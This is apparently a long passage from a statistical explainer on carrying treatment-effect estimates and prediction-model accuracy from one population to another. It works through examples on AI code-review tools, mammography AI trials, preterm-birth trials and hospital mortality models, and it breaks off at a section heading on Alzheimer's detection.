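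*Positivity* requires that every kind of person in the target could also have entered the trial. The trial can also include people unlike anyone in the target, since researchers can give them zero weight. A trial can include enough people with each characteristic and still lack people with a particular combination. For example, *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) describes a trial of medication for opioid use disorder that could not represent Hispanic women with a history of using both amphetamines and benzodiazepines. Researchers must then extrapolate from other participants or change the question. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes altering the target's mix on some characteristics and leaving the rest as they are. This makes the estimate more stable, but it then describes a slightly different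 population from the one the decision concerns.

The third condition is that people in the target population would get the same version of the treatment, and of the alternative to it, as people in the study. Scelo, Zugna and colleagues (2024), in *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting*, point out that current methods correct only for differences in people's characteristics. Anyone using these methods has to assume that the treatment, the social context and the way outcomes are measured don't differ. Researchers can check only one of the conditions, positivity, against data. For the others, they can at most calculate how wrong the answer would be if a condition failed to a given degree.

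### Weighting, regression and a combination of the two

*Inverse-odds weighting* makes the trial's participants resemble the target. Researchers pool the participants with a sample from the target and model the probability that a person with given characteristics x comes from the trial. Each participant's weight is the inverse of the odds of being in the trial:

w(x) = P(target | x) / P(trial | x)

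Suppose the company contributes the records of 100 reviewers, 20 junior and 80 senior. The pooled sample then has 90 juniors, 20 from the company and 70 from the trial, so each junior in the trial gets a weight of 20/70 = 0.29. It has 110 seniors, 80 from the company and 30 from the trial, so each senior in the trial gets a weight of 80/30 = 2.67. The trial's 70 juniors now count as 20 people and its 30 seniors as 80. The weighted average score is 0.4 higher with the tool than without it.

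The cost is precision, because the answer now rests mostly on 30 people. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / 219 ≈ 46

The 100 participants provide about as much information as 46 equally weighted ones would. Suppose scores within each seniority group have a standard deviation of 10 points, and half of each group used the tool. The 95% confidence interval for the trial's own average gain runs from 2.5 to 10.3 points, and the interval for the company's average gain runs from −5.4 to 6.2 points. The company therefore can't tell whether the tool would raise or lower its own staff's average score, even though the trial shows clearly that the tool helped its participants on average.

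Weighting gives unreliable estimates when some kinds of people are common in the target population but rare in the trial. If only 5 of the 100 participants had been senior, each would have had a weight of 16, and the effective sample size would have been about 8. One senior who performed unusually badly could then have changed the sign of the estimated effect.

Webster-Clark and colleagues also warn that weighting can enlarge a chance imbalance between the trial's two arms. Suppose 10% of one arm and 5% of the other are senior, while half the target population is. Using one set of weights for both arms changes these shares to about 58% and 39%, so the difference in outcomes between the arms reflects seniority as well as the tool. Weighting each arm to the target separately avoids this.

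In *outcome regression with standardisation*, researchers use the trial data to fit one model of the score with the tool and another of the score without it. They then apply both models to every person in the target sample and average the differences between the two predictions. In the example, this again gives 0.4.

Regression gives poor estimates when the model has the wrong shape, especially outside the range of the trial's data. Suppose every participant in another trial had less than ten years' experience, and the gain fell steadily from 10 points for a beginner to almost nothing at ten years. A straight line through these results predicts a loss of 15 points at 25 years. The gain may instead level off at zero, and the trial has no data to settle which is right. A researcher using weights would notice that no participant had 25 years' experience, but a regression produces a number for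 any input, often with a narrow interval.

*Doubly robust estimation* starts with the regression's answer for the target and corrects it using the regression's weighted errors in the trial. With m₁(x) and m₀(x) for the predicted scores with and without the tool, the estimate is:

average of m₁(x) − m₀(x) in the target
+ weighted average of y − m₁(x) among participants with the tool
− weighted average of y − m₀(x) among participants without it

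Suppose the regression ignores seniority and predicts a gain of 6.4 for everyone, which is 3.6 points too low for juniors and 8.4 too high for seniors. With the right weights, the correction is 0.2 × 3.6 − 0.8 × 8.4 = −6.0, which brings the estimate back to 0.4. If the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the errors average to zero within each seniority group, so the correction is zero and the estimate is still 0.4. If both ignore seniority, the estimate is 6.4, the same as with no adjustment.

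The method gives a sound answer in large samples if either model is right. It also lets researchers fit both models with flexible machine learning, which makes it less likely that a model has the wrong form. But it can't correct for an effect modifier that nobody recorded. If the tool works well on Python and badly on C++, and the trial didn't record which language people were reviewing, all three methods can give the same wrong answer.

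Datasets often record characteristics more crudely than the models assume. Webster-Clark and colleagues demonstrate the methods by transporting the results of a chemotherapy trial with 3,871 participants to 46,739 women in an American cancer registry. The status of HER2, a protein that affects how breast cancer behaves, was unknown for 53% of the trial's patients but only 10% of the registry's. The researchers had to merge "negative" and "unknown" into one category in both datasets. The two populations differed so much in age and HER2 status that weighting could not fully balance the other characteristics.

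A company or hospital may also be unable to share individual records. Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a way around this in *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, their framework for studies of medicines, which the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology has endorsed. If the target can supply only averages and percentages, researchers can choose weights that make the trial's averages match the target's. The software company would have to disclose only that 20% of its reviewers are junior. Adamson and colleagues note that methods for this situation are still relatively undeveloped.

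It is worth checking that an effect really varies with a modifier before relying on it. In the invented trial, the effects on juniors and seniors differ by 12 points (95% interval 3.4 to 20.6). Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, recommend testing for such variation first and stopping if there is no credible sign of it. This is sensible advice for deciding which patients to treat, but it is less suitable for transport, because a trial too small to detect an effect modifier gives little assurance that its average effect will hold elsewhere.

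### A simulated trial of AI-assisted defect detection

Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, compared these methods in a simulation of a problem much like the company's. Software engineering researchers often recruit students because professionals are expensive and hard to reach. Frattini and colleagues knew of no earlier use of transportability methods in their field.

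Frattini and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated reviewers with varying years of experience and made experienced reviewers less likely to enter the trial. About 175 entered, and the other 825 or so served as the target population. The benefit of AI assistance for defect detection decreased nonlinearly with experience. The true average effect was 16.7 on an arbitrary scale. They repeated the simulation 50 times and estimated the effect in four ways.

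Simply comparing the trial's arms greatly overestimated the effect in the new population, because most of the trial's participants were inexperienced reviewers, whom the AI helped most. A linear regression that let the effect vary with experience gave a much closer estimate, but it was still too high. Weighting and standardised regression both gave estimates centred near the true value. The weighted estimates varied far more from run to run, because a few experienced participants sometimes received very large weights.

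Frattini and colleagues attribute the linear regression's error to fitting a straight line to a curve. That is probably only part of the reason, because their standardised regression also fits straight lines, one for each arm. It differs in averaging its predictions over the target population's mix of experience. The linear regression also had no separate term for the tool, which forced the estimated benefit to be zero for a reviewer with no experience.

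The result favours regression over weighting for a trial of this size, at least when there is one modifier and its relation to the benefit is smooth. It is not evidence that transport works for real programmers, because Frattini and colleagues made experience the only modifier and recorded it perfectly, which guaranteed exchangeability.

### The same tool, compared with the same alternative

An AI tool may change several times before its trial is published, whereas a drug's formula normally stays the same from the trial to the clinic. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which gives 33 guidelines for trials that randomise people's access to AI, advises researchers to fix the model version for the length of the trial and record its settings. It also asks them to state the population, task, organisation and AI implementation to which their findings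 should apply, and what evidence would be needed to apply them more widely. On this view, a single trial is informative about "a specific configuration" and does not measure the effect of AI in general.

The guidelines also warn that people in the control group may use AI without permission. Suppose 30% of the junior reviewers in a control group secretly use a chatbot as good as the tool under test. A tool that adds 10 points will then appear to add only 7. That estimate is about right for an office where 30% of juniors already use the same chatbot, but too low for one where nobody uses AI. Control groups will also change as free chatbots improve and more people use them, so the "no tool" condition can differ from year to year.

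The guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, stricter than the usual 0.05. In the invented trial, the average gain would meet this threshold, with a p-value of about 0.001, but the difference between juniors and seniors would narrowly miss it, at about 0.006. The company's estimate of 0.4 depends on that difference. Researchers who expect others to apply their results in new settings may therefore need a larger trial, or one that recruits more of the people who are hard to find.

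In breast screening, "using AI" refers to several different treatments. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes two of them. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, software sorted mammograms by risk and gave the radiologists decision support. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. An estimate from one of these studies doesn't apply to the other arrangement, even for the same women.

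MASAI also illustrates how much the comparator matters. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's results for almost 106,000 women randomised to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers were diagnosed between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out a 20% increase, the margin the researchers set in advance, but doesn't establish a reduction.

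European guidelines recommend two readers per mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain this. In a country where one radiologist reads each mammogram, the relevant comparison is between AI-supported reading and one radiologist without AI. Reweighting the data from the Swedish trial cannot provide this comparison, because nobody in the trial had her mammogram read by a single radiologist without AI.

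Data from elsewhere can help fill the gap. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* gives figures for one radiologist and for two in a Danish region, where a further review settles disagreements between the two.

| Reading | Country | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI-supported | Sweden | 80.5% | 98.5% |
| Two radiologists | Sweden | 73.8% | 98.5% |
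| Two radiologists, with arbitration | Denmark | 73.9% | 97.9% |
| First radiologist alone | Denmark | 63.7% | 97.8% |

AI support raised the sensitivity of two radiologists by 6.7 percentage points in Sweden, and adding a second radiologist raised sensitivity by 10.2 points in Denmark. The sum suggests a gain of about 17 points for a country with single reading. This assumes that both differences would hold there, and that radiologists perform the same whether or not they know a colleague will also read the images. The gain would be smaller if, for example, radiologists are more careful when they read alone.

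The software could also increase the workload in a new country. In Sweden, it reduced the number of readings because most mammograms needed one radiologist instead of two. In a country that already uses one radiologist per mammogram, the same procedure would add a second reading for every high-risk mammogram. A country without enough radiologists for the extra readings would have to use a version of the tool that the trial did not test.

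*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares an AI system with the first human reader across five screening services, which is closer to what such a country needs. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the human reader, and would have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, against 5.5%. These figures describe the software's own decisions, so they support only a claim about its performance, not about what a radiologist working with it would find.

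Recall habits differ between programmes as well. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, an interim analysis of MASAI found recall rates of 2.2% with AI support and 2.0% without. The first readers in the five services wanted to recall more than twice that share. Part of the gap exists because a first reader's decision isn't final. If the rest reflects how readily radiologists act on a suspicion, the same software could have a different effect on women of the same age and risk. In a selection diagram, an S node would point to the decision to recall, and adjusting for the women's characteristics would not remove it.

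### Does reweighting work in practice?

The best test of an effect estimated for a new population is to compare it with the effect measured there. Few studies have the data to do this. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, searched the literature up to December 2024 and found 64 studies that had carried an effect from one population to another. Of these, 44 mainly developed methods. The other 20 applied existing methods to a practical question, and only nine of those had complete treatment and outcome data from the new population.

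Without such data, a striking result can be hard to interpret. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) uses CRASH-3, a trial of the drug tranexamic acid for brain injury, to estimate the drug's effect in a French registry. The trial had more than 9,000 patients in 29 countries, and the registry had over 8,000 at 23 trauma centres. After adjustment for six characteristics, including age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, the estimated benefit almost disappeared. The drug may do little for French patients, or the six characteristics may leave out something important. Nobody knows the true effect in the registry, so the analysis can't distinguish these explanations.

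Virkud, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2025), in *Clarifying contradictions*, made a direct comparison using data from two randomised trials of 17OHP-C, a hormone injection intended to prevent repeat preterm births. In the Meis trial, with 463 women in the United States, the injection lowered the risk by 18.6 percentage points. In the PROLONG trial, with 1,708 women in nine countries, it showed no benefit, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug. The trials used the same protocol and formulation, so they avoided most of the version and comparator problems that affect AI tools.

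The leading explanation was that the Meis women were at higher risk. Among women given placebo, 54.9% in the Meis trial had a preterm birth, compared with 21.9% in PROLONG. The Meis women also had more previous preterm births, and 59% were non-Hispanic Black, compared with 7% in PROLONG. If measured differences like these explained the conflict, using each trial's data to estimate the effect in the other's participants should reproduce the other's result. Virkud and colleagues tested this in both directions, using a doubly robust estimator with machine learning.

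| Direction | Effect carried over (95% interval) | Effect observed in the target (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meis to PROLONG | −18.6 points (−55.9 to 8.8) | 1.2 points (−3.0 to 5.3) |
| PROLONG to Meis | 5.2 points (−17.3 to 18.1) | −18.6 points (−28.2 to −9.2) |

Adjusting for the measured differences did not bring the trials' results closer together. Virkud and colleagues suspect that at least one assumption failed, perhaps because neither trial recorded an important effect modifier, but the intervals are too wide to be sure. The interval for the prediction from Meis to PROLONG includes the observed result, but also a fall of 55.9 percentage points, which is impossible in a population where only 21.9% of untreated women had a preterm birth. The populations probably overlap too little for the Meis data to give a useful prediction.

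Using a ratio wouldn't have resolved the conflict either. Treatment in the Meis trial multiplied the risk by 0.66. In PROLONG, the same ratio would have lowered the risk from 21.9% to about 14.5%, a fall of 7.4 points. PROLONG's interval excludes a fall that large.

One pair of trials can't show how often reweighting fails. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined 680 studies covering 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, drawn from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. They tested whether intervals computed from other sites' data, after adjustment for participants' measured characteristics, contained a site's own result as often as they should.

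The adjusted intervals missed the right answer too often, sometimes more often than unadjusted intervals. This can happen because adjustment may narrow an interval without moving its centre closer to the right answer. Jin and colleagues also cite work by Lu and colleagues in which differences in who took part explained less than 10% of the variation in effects between sites. These results are discouraging because laboratories following a shared protocol should be an easy case. A study that recorded modifiers chosen for a particular effect might do better, but researchers rarely know beforehand which ones to choose.

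Jin and colleagues found that, on a standardised scale, the part of the difference between sites that adjustment can't remove was usually no larger than the difference in measured characteristics. They therefore propose using measured differences to decide how far to widen an interval, even when adjusting for them doesn't correct the estimate. The software company's workforce differs greatly from the trial's in seniority, so the company should expect substantial differences in things nobody recorded, and its interval of −5.4 to 6.2 is probably too narrow.

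Adamson and colleagues call transport "a powerful tool", which is more optimistic than these tests justify. But they tell researchers not to attempt it when exchangeability or positivity is implausible, or when important effect modifiers are missing from the data. In those cases they suggest describing the differences between the populations, asking experts how much those differences matter, or collecting new data in the target population. They call for systematic comparisons between transported estimates and local evidence, to establish when the estimates can replace local evidence.

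The company would benefit most from new data on its senior reviewers, who make up 80% of its staff but only 30 of the trial's participants. If it randomised 70 of its seniors and combined their results with the trial's, the margin of error on its estimate would fall from 5.8 points to about 3.3. It could also check whether its seniors respond like those in the trial. If they don't, it should rely on its own results for them.

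## Estimating a prediction model's accuracy where outcomes are unknown

A hospital can run a model on its own patients long before it knows whether the predictions are right. Suppose a hospital is considering a model that predicts death within a year of discharge. It has records of its patients' characteristics, but it began following patients after discharge only last month. The vendor has tested the model on 1,000 patients elsewhere and knows which of them died. The hospital wants to combine the vendor's outcomes with its own patients' characteristics to estimate how accurate the model would be for them.

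Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, prove that a model's accuracy can be estimated in a population where outcomes are unknown if two conditions hold. First, patients with the same recorded characteristics must have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. Second, positivity must hold, as it must for treatment effects. Statisticians call it *covariate shift* when the mix of inputs changes but the relation of the outcome to the inputs does not.

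### Prediction error modifiers

Suppose that at both hospitals 5% of patients under 75 and 30% of older patients die within a year. The model correctly predicts a risk of 5% for younger patients but predicts only 20% for older patients. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). For older patients it is 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.22, and for younger patients it is about 0.05.

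The vendor's patients are 80% under 75, which gives an overall error score of 0.082. Only 40% of the hospital's patients are under 75, so the score there would be 0.151. The error nearly doubles even though neither the model nor anyone's risk has changed.

In this example, age is what Steingrimsson and colleagues call a *prediction error modifier*, meaning that the size of a given model's errors varies with it. If a prediction error modifier is more common in one population than the other, the source's accuracy figure is unlikely to apply in the target. The vendor can look for these modifiers by checking whether errors differ between groups in its own test data. It has to check each model and each measure of accuracy separately, because a characteristic that affects one may not affect another.

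Correcting the model would not remove the difference between the hospitals' scores. If it predicted the true risk of 30% for older patients, it would still score 0.080 in the source and 0.145 in the target, because deaths among older patients are neither rare nor certain and are therefore harder to predict.

### The weighted error formula

To estimate the error in the target, Steingrimsson and colleagues weight each source patient's error by how common such patients are in the target:

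estimated target error = Σ w(xᵢ) × (yᵢ − g(xᵢ))² / n_target

The sum runs over the source patients in the test data. For each patient i, xᵢ is the recorded characteristics, g(xᵢ) is the model's prediction and yᵢ is the actual outcome, so the squared term is the model's squared error on that patient. The weight w(xᵢ) is the inverse-odds weight used above for treatment effects. Dividing by n_target, the number of target patients in the test data, turns the weighted total into an average.

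If the hospital contributes the characteristics of 1,000 patients, 400 younger and 600 older, each of the vendor's 800 younger patients gets a weight of 400/800 = 0.5, and each of its 200 older patients gets 600/200 = 3. The weighted errors add up to 151, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.151, the correct average error for the hospital.

The formula gave the right answer even though the model underestimates older patients' risk, because it uses the errors the model actually made. It therefore works equally well for good and bad models. Steingrimsson and colleagues emphasise that the two populations must share one true relation between characteristics and outcome, but that no model needs to have captured it. This matters because hardly any clinical model is exactly right.

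The weights may also need to include characteristics that the model ignores. For example, if the hospital's older patients are frailer than the vendor's, patients of the same age will not have the same risk in both places. Weighting by age alone would then give a wrong estimate of the model's accuracy, even if age is the model's only input, but weighting by both age and frailty could correct the error.

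### A simulation with a known answer

Steingrimsson and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data with one characteristic, X, that ranged from 0 to 10. As X increased, the outcome rose along a curve and became more variable. People with a high X were more likely to belong to the target. Each of the 10,000 runs had 1,000 people, half for building the models and half for testing them. One model used the correct curve, and the other wrongly used a straight line. The researchers fitted each model twice, once in the ordinary way and once giving more weight to source members who resembled the target.

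| Model and fitting method | True error in target | Unweighted source estimate | Weighted estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curve, ordinary fit | 45.8 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| Straight line, ordinary fit | 66.3 | 34.5 | 66.3 |
| Curve, weighted fit | 46.2 | 22.8 | 46.2 |
| Straight line, weighted fit | 58.0 | 43.6 | 57.9 |

The correct model's estimated error in the source was less than half its true error in the target. Nearly all of the target error came from random variation in the outcome that no model could have predicted. This variation averages about 45 in the target and 22 in the source.

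A developer who compared the two straight lines only on source data would pick the wrong one for the target. The ordinary fit has the lower error in the source (34.5 against 43.6) but the higher error in the target (66.3 against 58.0). Developers routinely choose between models by comparing errors on held-out source data, and Steingrimsson and colleagues recommend weighting those errors too.

The simulation satisfied both conditions by design, and the researchers used the correct form of model for the weights. The table averages over many runs, so it shows that the weighted estimate is right on average but not how far off a single estimate might be. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that reweighted accuracy estimates can perform poorly when researchers estimate the weights badly.

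Two alternatives depend less on the weights. As with treatment effects, researchers can use regression with standardisation, here modelling the expected error instead of the outcome, or combine this with weighting in a doubly robust estimate. Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, compared the three approaches on data from the American National Lung Screening Trial. They divided its participants into a simulated source and target 1,000 times, so they knew the outcomes in both. Modelling the error gave the most stable estimates, followed by the doubly robust method and then weighting.

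### When equal averages are not enough

Carrying over a model's error requires more than carrying over an average treatment effect, which requires only that similar people have the same average outcomes in both settings, or even just the same average gain. Suppose a model predicts that a certain type of patient will stay in hospital for five days. In the source, half of these patients stay four days and half stay six. In the target, half stay one day and half stay nine. The average stay is five days in both places, but the average squared error is 1 in the source and 16 in the target. Weighting the source patients can't correct this, because every source patient of this type has a squared error of 1.

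The problem does not arise for outcomes that either happen or don't, such as death. The average of such an outcome is its probability, which determines the whole distribution, so having equal averages at every combination of characteristics is equivalent to the first condition.

### Extending the method to AUROC

AUROC compares patients who had the outcome with patients who didn't, so it can't be computed from one patient's error at a time. In *Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model*, Li, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) worked out how to estimate it for a target population without outcome data. They took a lung cancer model developed on participants in the National Lung Screening Trial and estimated its AUROC for a nationally representative sample of Americans.

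The weighted AUROC pairs every case with every non-case in the source and weights each pair by the product of the two patients' weights. In the example, a pair of an older patient who died and a younger one who survived has a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and a pair of two older patients has a weight of 9. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.72 in the source and 0.69 in the target. It is lower in the target because far more of the pairs there consist of two older patients, who get the same score from the model. Multiplying the weights also makes the estimate less stable.

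*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives similar formulas for other measures and for several sources at once. The estimated sensitivity is the total weight of the cases that the model flags divided by the total weight of all cases. If the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, the model catches 60 of the 100 deaths in the vendor's data. The weighted estimate of its sensitivity at the hospital is 180/200 = 90%, because most of the deaths there are among older patients. Using several sources also makes positivity easier to satisfy, since each kind of target patient needs to appear in at least one source, not in all of them.

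### What happens if the relation has changed?

None of these methods can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcome without outcome labels from the target. Suppose half of the hospital's older patients die within a year, not 30%. The model's true Brier score at the hospital is then 0.223, but the weighted estimate is still 0.151. The vendor's data and the hospital's list of patient characteristics are the same at either death rate, so no calculation based on them can reveal the difference.

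Researchers can still calculate how much such a change would matter. In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023) do this by varying a single number, η. They assume that, for every type of patient, the odds of an outcome such as death are e^η times as high in the target as in the source. If η is zero, the first condition holds. A positive η means that patients in the target are at higher risk than similar patients in the source, and a negative η means lower risk.

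Few doctors could say what value of η is plausible, but they may have a reasonable idea of how many patients die. Each value of η implies an overall death rate in the target, so the researchers use a plausible range of death rates to choose the range of η. For the hospital in the example, the results are:

| Odds of death compared with the source | η | Implied death rate | Estimated Brier score |
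| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | −0.69 | 11.6% | 0.098 |
| The same | 0 | 20.0% | 0.151 |
| Double | 0.69 | 31.5% | 0.225 |

If the hospital would reject any model with a score above 0.20, it can work out when its decision would change. The score reaches 0.20 when the odds are about 1.6 times those in the source, which implies a death rate of about 28%. The hospital then has to judge whether more than 28% of its patients are likely to die within a year. Regional death statistics might help, even if they can't be linked to individual patients.

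Steingrimsson and colleagues applied the analysis to a study of heart disease in which some patients agreed to be randomised and others declined. The source was a group of patients who declined randomisation and had surgery, and the target was the randomised patients who had surgery. In the source, 18.6% of patients died within ten years. The researchers considered death rates in the target from half to twice that figure, which corresponded to values of η from −0.95 to 1.25. The estimated Brier score ranged from 0.11 to 0.27.

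Most of that wide range comes from the assumed number of deaths. A rule that gave every patient a risk of 18.6% would score about 0.09 at the lowest death rate and 0.27 at the highest. A sensitivity analysis of the Brier score is therefore easier to interpret alongside the same analysis for a simple rule like this one.

The method also assumes that everyone's odds of death shift by the same factor. Suppose instead that 20% of both the younger and the older patients at the hospital die. The overall death rate would be 20%, exactly what the source data predict, so the analysis would set η to zero and estimate an AUROC of 0.69. But age would no longer predict death, and the true AUROC would be 0.50, a possibility that the overall death rate alone is not enough to rule out.

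Data from several sources allow a partial check of the assumptions. If two source hospitals give clearly different estimates for the same target, at least one assumption is wrong, although the data don't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because both hospitals may differ from the target in the same way.

Sometimes researchers know why the relation between patients' characteristics and outcomes is likely to differ between the source and the target. If doctors at the source give statins to most high-risk patients and doctors at the target give them to few, similar patients will have different outcomes. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) shows how to estimate how well a model would perform under a specified treatment policy, such as nobody taking statins. The method uses the patients who were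 treated that way and gives more weight to those whose characteristics made such treatment unlikely. It requires records of who received the treatment and of every common cause of treatment and outcome, and some patients of each type must have been treated according to the policy.

### Using only summary statistics

A hospital may be unable to share even individual patients' characteristics. *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) proposes a method that needs only averages and percentages from the target. The method weights the source patients so that their averages match the target's, as in the similar approach to treatment effects. Many sets of weights usually do this, so the method picks the set closest to equal weighting, then computes the model's accuracy on the weighted source patients.

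Averages leave out how characteristics combine. If half of a hospital's patients have diabetes and half have heart failure, anywhere from none to half could have both. El-Hay and Yanover tested how much this matters in simulations where a model's AUROC fell from about 0.85 in the source to 0.73 in the target. When the correlations between characteristics were similar in the source and target, the estimated AUROC was off by 0.011 on average. When the correlations differed strongly, the average error was 0.043, much smaller than the fall in AUROC.

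The results on real data were less consistent. El-Hay and Yanover used British primary care records to estimate how well three stroke risk scores had performed in other databases. For one score, ATRIA, the confidence interval of the estimate overlapped the actual AUROC in three of six databases. In two of the other three, the estimate was still closer to the actual AUROC than the British AUROC was.

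*Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2025) reports a larger test on five US data sources, with each used in turn as the source and the others as targets. For AUROC, 95% of the estimates were within 0.03 of the actual value. For calibration-in-the-large, which compares the average predicted risk with the observed frequency of the outcome, 95% were within 0.08. An AUROC error of 0.03 would be small enough for many decisions, such as choosing which of several models to test further.

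These figures don't show that the method would do as well for a hospital with no outcomes at all. *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, a 2023 report by El-Hay and colleagues, describes an implementation that uses the target's statistics separately for patients with and without the outcome. To produce those statistics, someone in the target must already have counted outcomes. The separate statistics also let the method detect some changes in the relation between inputs and outcome. If age had stopped predicting death at the hospital in the example, the statistics would show that the patients who died were no older than the survivors.

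Outcome counts also make some measures much easier to estimate. The 2025 benchmark's 95th-percentile error for the Brier score was only 0.0002. In the 2023 report, which also used five US databases, the outcomes affected between 0.3% and 4.6% of patients. When an outcome is that rare, its frequency largely determines the Brier score, so anyone who knows the frequency can estimate the score well without knowing much about the model. The benchmark's error was 0.07 for a scaled version of the score, which measures the improvement over predicting the average risk for everyone.

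Poor overlap between the populations was also a problem. In one database in the 2023 report, 97% of patients were 65 or older, and in another fewer than 1% were. The method gave no estimate for some pairs of databases, probably because too few source patients resembled those in the target. For models that used only age and sex, its estimate was sometimes further from the model's true accuracy in the target than the accuracy measured in the source was. In some of those cases, the version with 84 additional medical characteristics gave no estimate, which suggests that using only age and sex had hidden a large difference between the populations.

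El-Hay and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a model will probably have to be tested on actual outcomes eventually. They recommended their method for comparing candidate models and ruling out poor ones early. The hospital in the example could use it to narrow its list of models during the first year, then test the remaining ones once it has its own outcomes.

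## Which measures of accuracy should stay stable and which should change

Once the hospital has its own outcome data, it may find that the model's AUROC has dropped while its predicted risks still match the observed death rates, or that the AUROC has held steady while the predicted risks no longer match. Either result could mean that the model is failing, or only that the hospital treats a different mix of patients. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025), the result a hospital should expect depends on whether the model predicts an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects.

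Van Amsterdam defines a *case-mix shift* as a change in how common the causes are while the mechanism that turns causes into effects stays the same. A prognostic model usually works from causes to an effect, for example from age and cholesterol to a future heart attack, so a case-mix shift changes the distribution of its inputs. A diagnostic model usually works from effects to their cause, for example from chest pain to a heart attack in progress, so a case-mix shift changes how common the disease is. With X for the inputs and Y for the outcome, the selection diagram is S → X → Y for prognosis and S → Y → X for diagnosis.

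Calibration depends on P(Y | X), the frequency of the outcome among patients with given inputs. Discrimination depends on P(X | Y), because sensitivity is calculated only from cases, specificity only from non-cases, and AUROC from a comparison of the two groups. In the prognosis diagram, holding X fixed blocks the path from S to Y, so P(Y | X) is the same in both populations. In the diagnosis diagram, holding Y fixed blocks the path from S to X, so P(X | Y) is the same.

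### Predicting an effect from its causes

Suppose the vendor has corrected its model so that it predicts the true risk of death within a year, which is 5% for patients under 75 and 30% for older patients. The predictions are still right at the hospital, where 60% of patients are older instead of 20%. But the correction hasn't changed how the model ranks patients, so its AUROC still falls from 0.72 to 0.69. If the hospital flags every older patient, sensitivity still rises from 60% to 90%, and specificity falls from 84% to 48%.

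Discrimination can also improve when a model is moved to a new setting. Van Amsterdam says this happens when fewer patients have a risk near 50%, but discrimination also depends on how widely the risks vary. If only 10% of patients were older, more patients would have a risk far from 50%, yet the AUROC would be only 0.66 because nearly everyone would have the same risk.

Calibration is certain to carry over only if the model was right for every type of patient in the source and positivity holds. The vendor's original model underestimated older patients' risk by 10 points. Its average gap between predicted and true risk across all patients is 2 points in the source and 6 at the hospital.

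### Predicting a cause from its effects

A disease test might have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% in both the source and the target. If 7% of patients in the source have the disease, then out of 10,000 patients the test flags 420 of the 700 cases and 465 of the 9,300 non-cases, so its positive predictive value is 420/885, or 47%. If only 2% of patients in the target have the disease, the test flags 120 of 200 cases and 490 of 9,800 non-cases, and its positive predictive value falls to 120/610, or 20%. Doctors would see the share of false alarms rise from about half to four in five. The same arithmetic applies to a sepsis alert that moves between hospitals with different sepsis rates.

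| Measure | Death model, source and target | Disease test, source and target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 60%, 90% | 60%, 60% |
| Specificity | 84%, 48% | 95%, 95% |
| AUROC | 0.72, 0.69 | 0.78, 0.78 |
| Share of flagged patients with the outcome | 30%, 30% | 47%, 20% |

A hospital that knows how common the disease is among its patients can correct the predicted risks with Bayes' rule. The odds of disease are 0.07/0.93 = 0.075 in the source and 0.02/0.98 = 0.020 in the target, so the target odds are 0.27 times the source odds. Multiplying a flagged patient's odds by 0.27 turns a risk of 47% into 20%. In a logistic regression, this means changing only the intercept. The developers of the Salt Lake City heart program expected other laboratories to make this correction.

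Some inputs are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. Van Amsterdam's example is yellow fingers, which help predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If the share of smokers changes, both calibration and discrimination can change.

### Two ways to detect Alzheimer's disease

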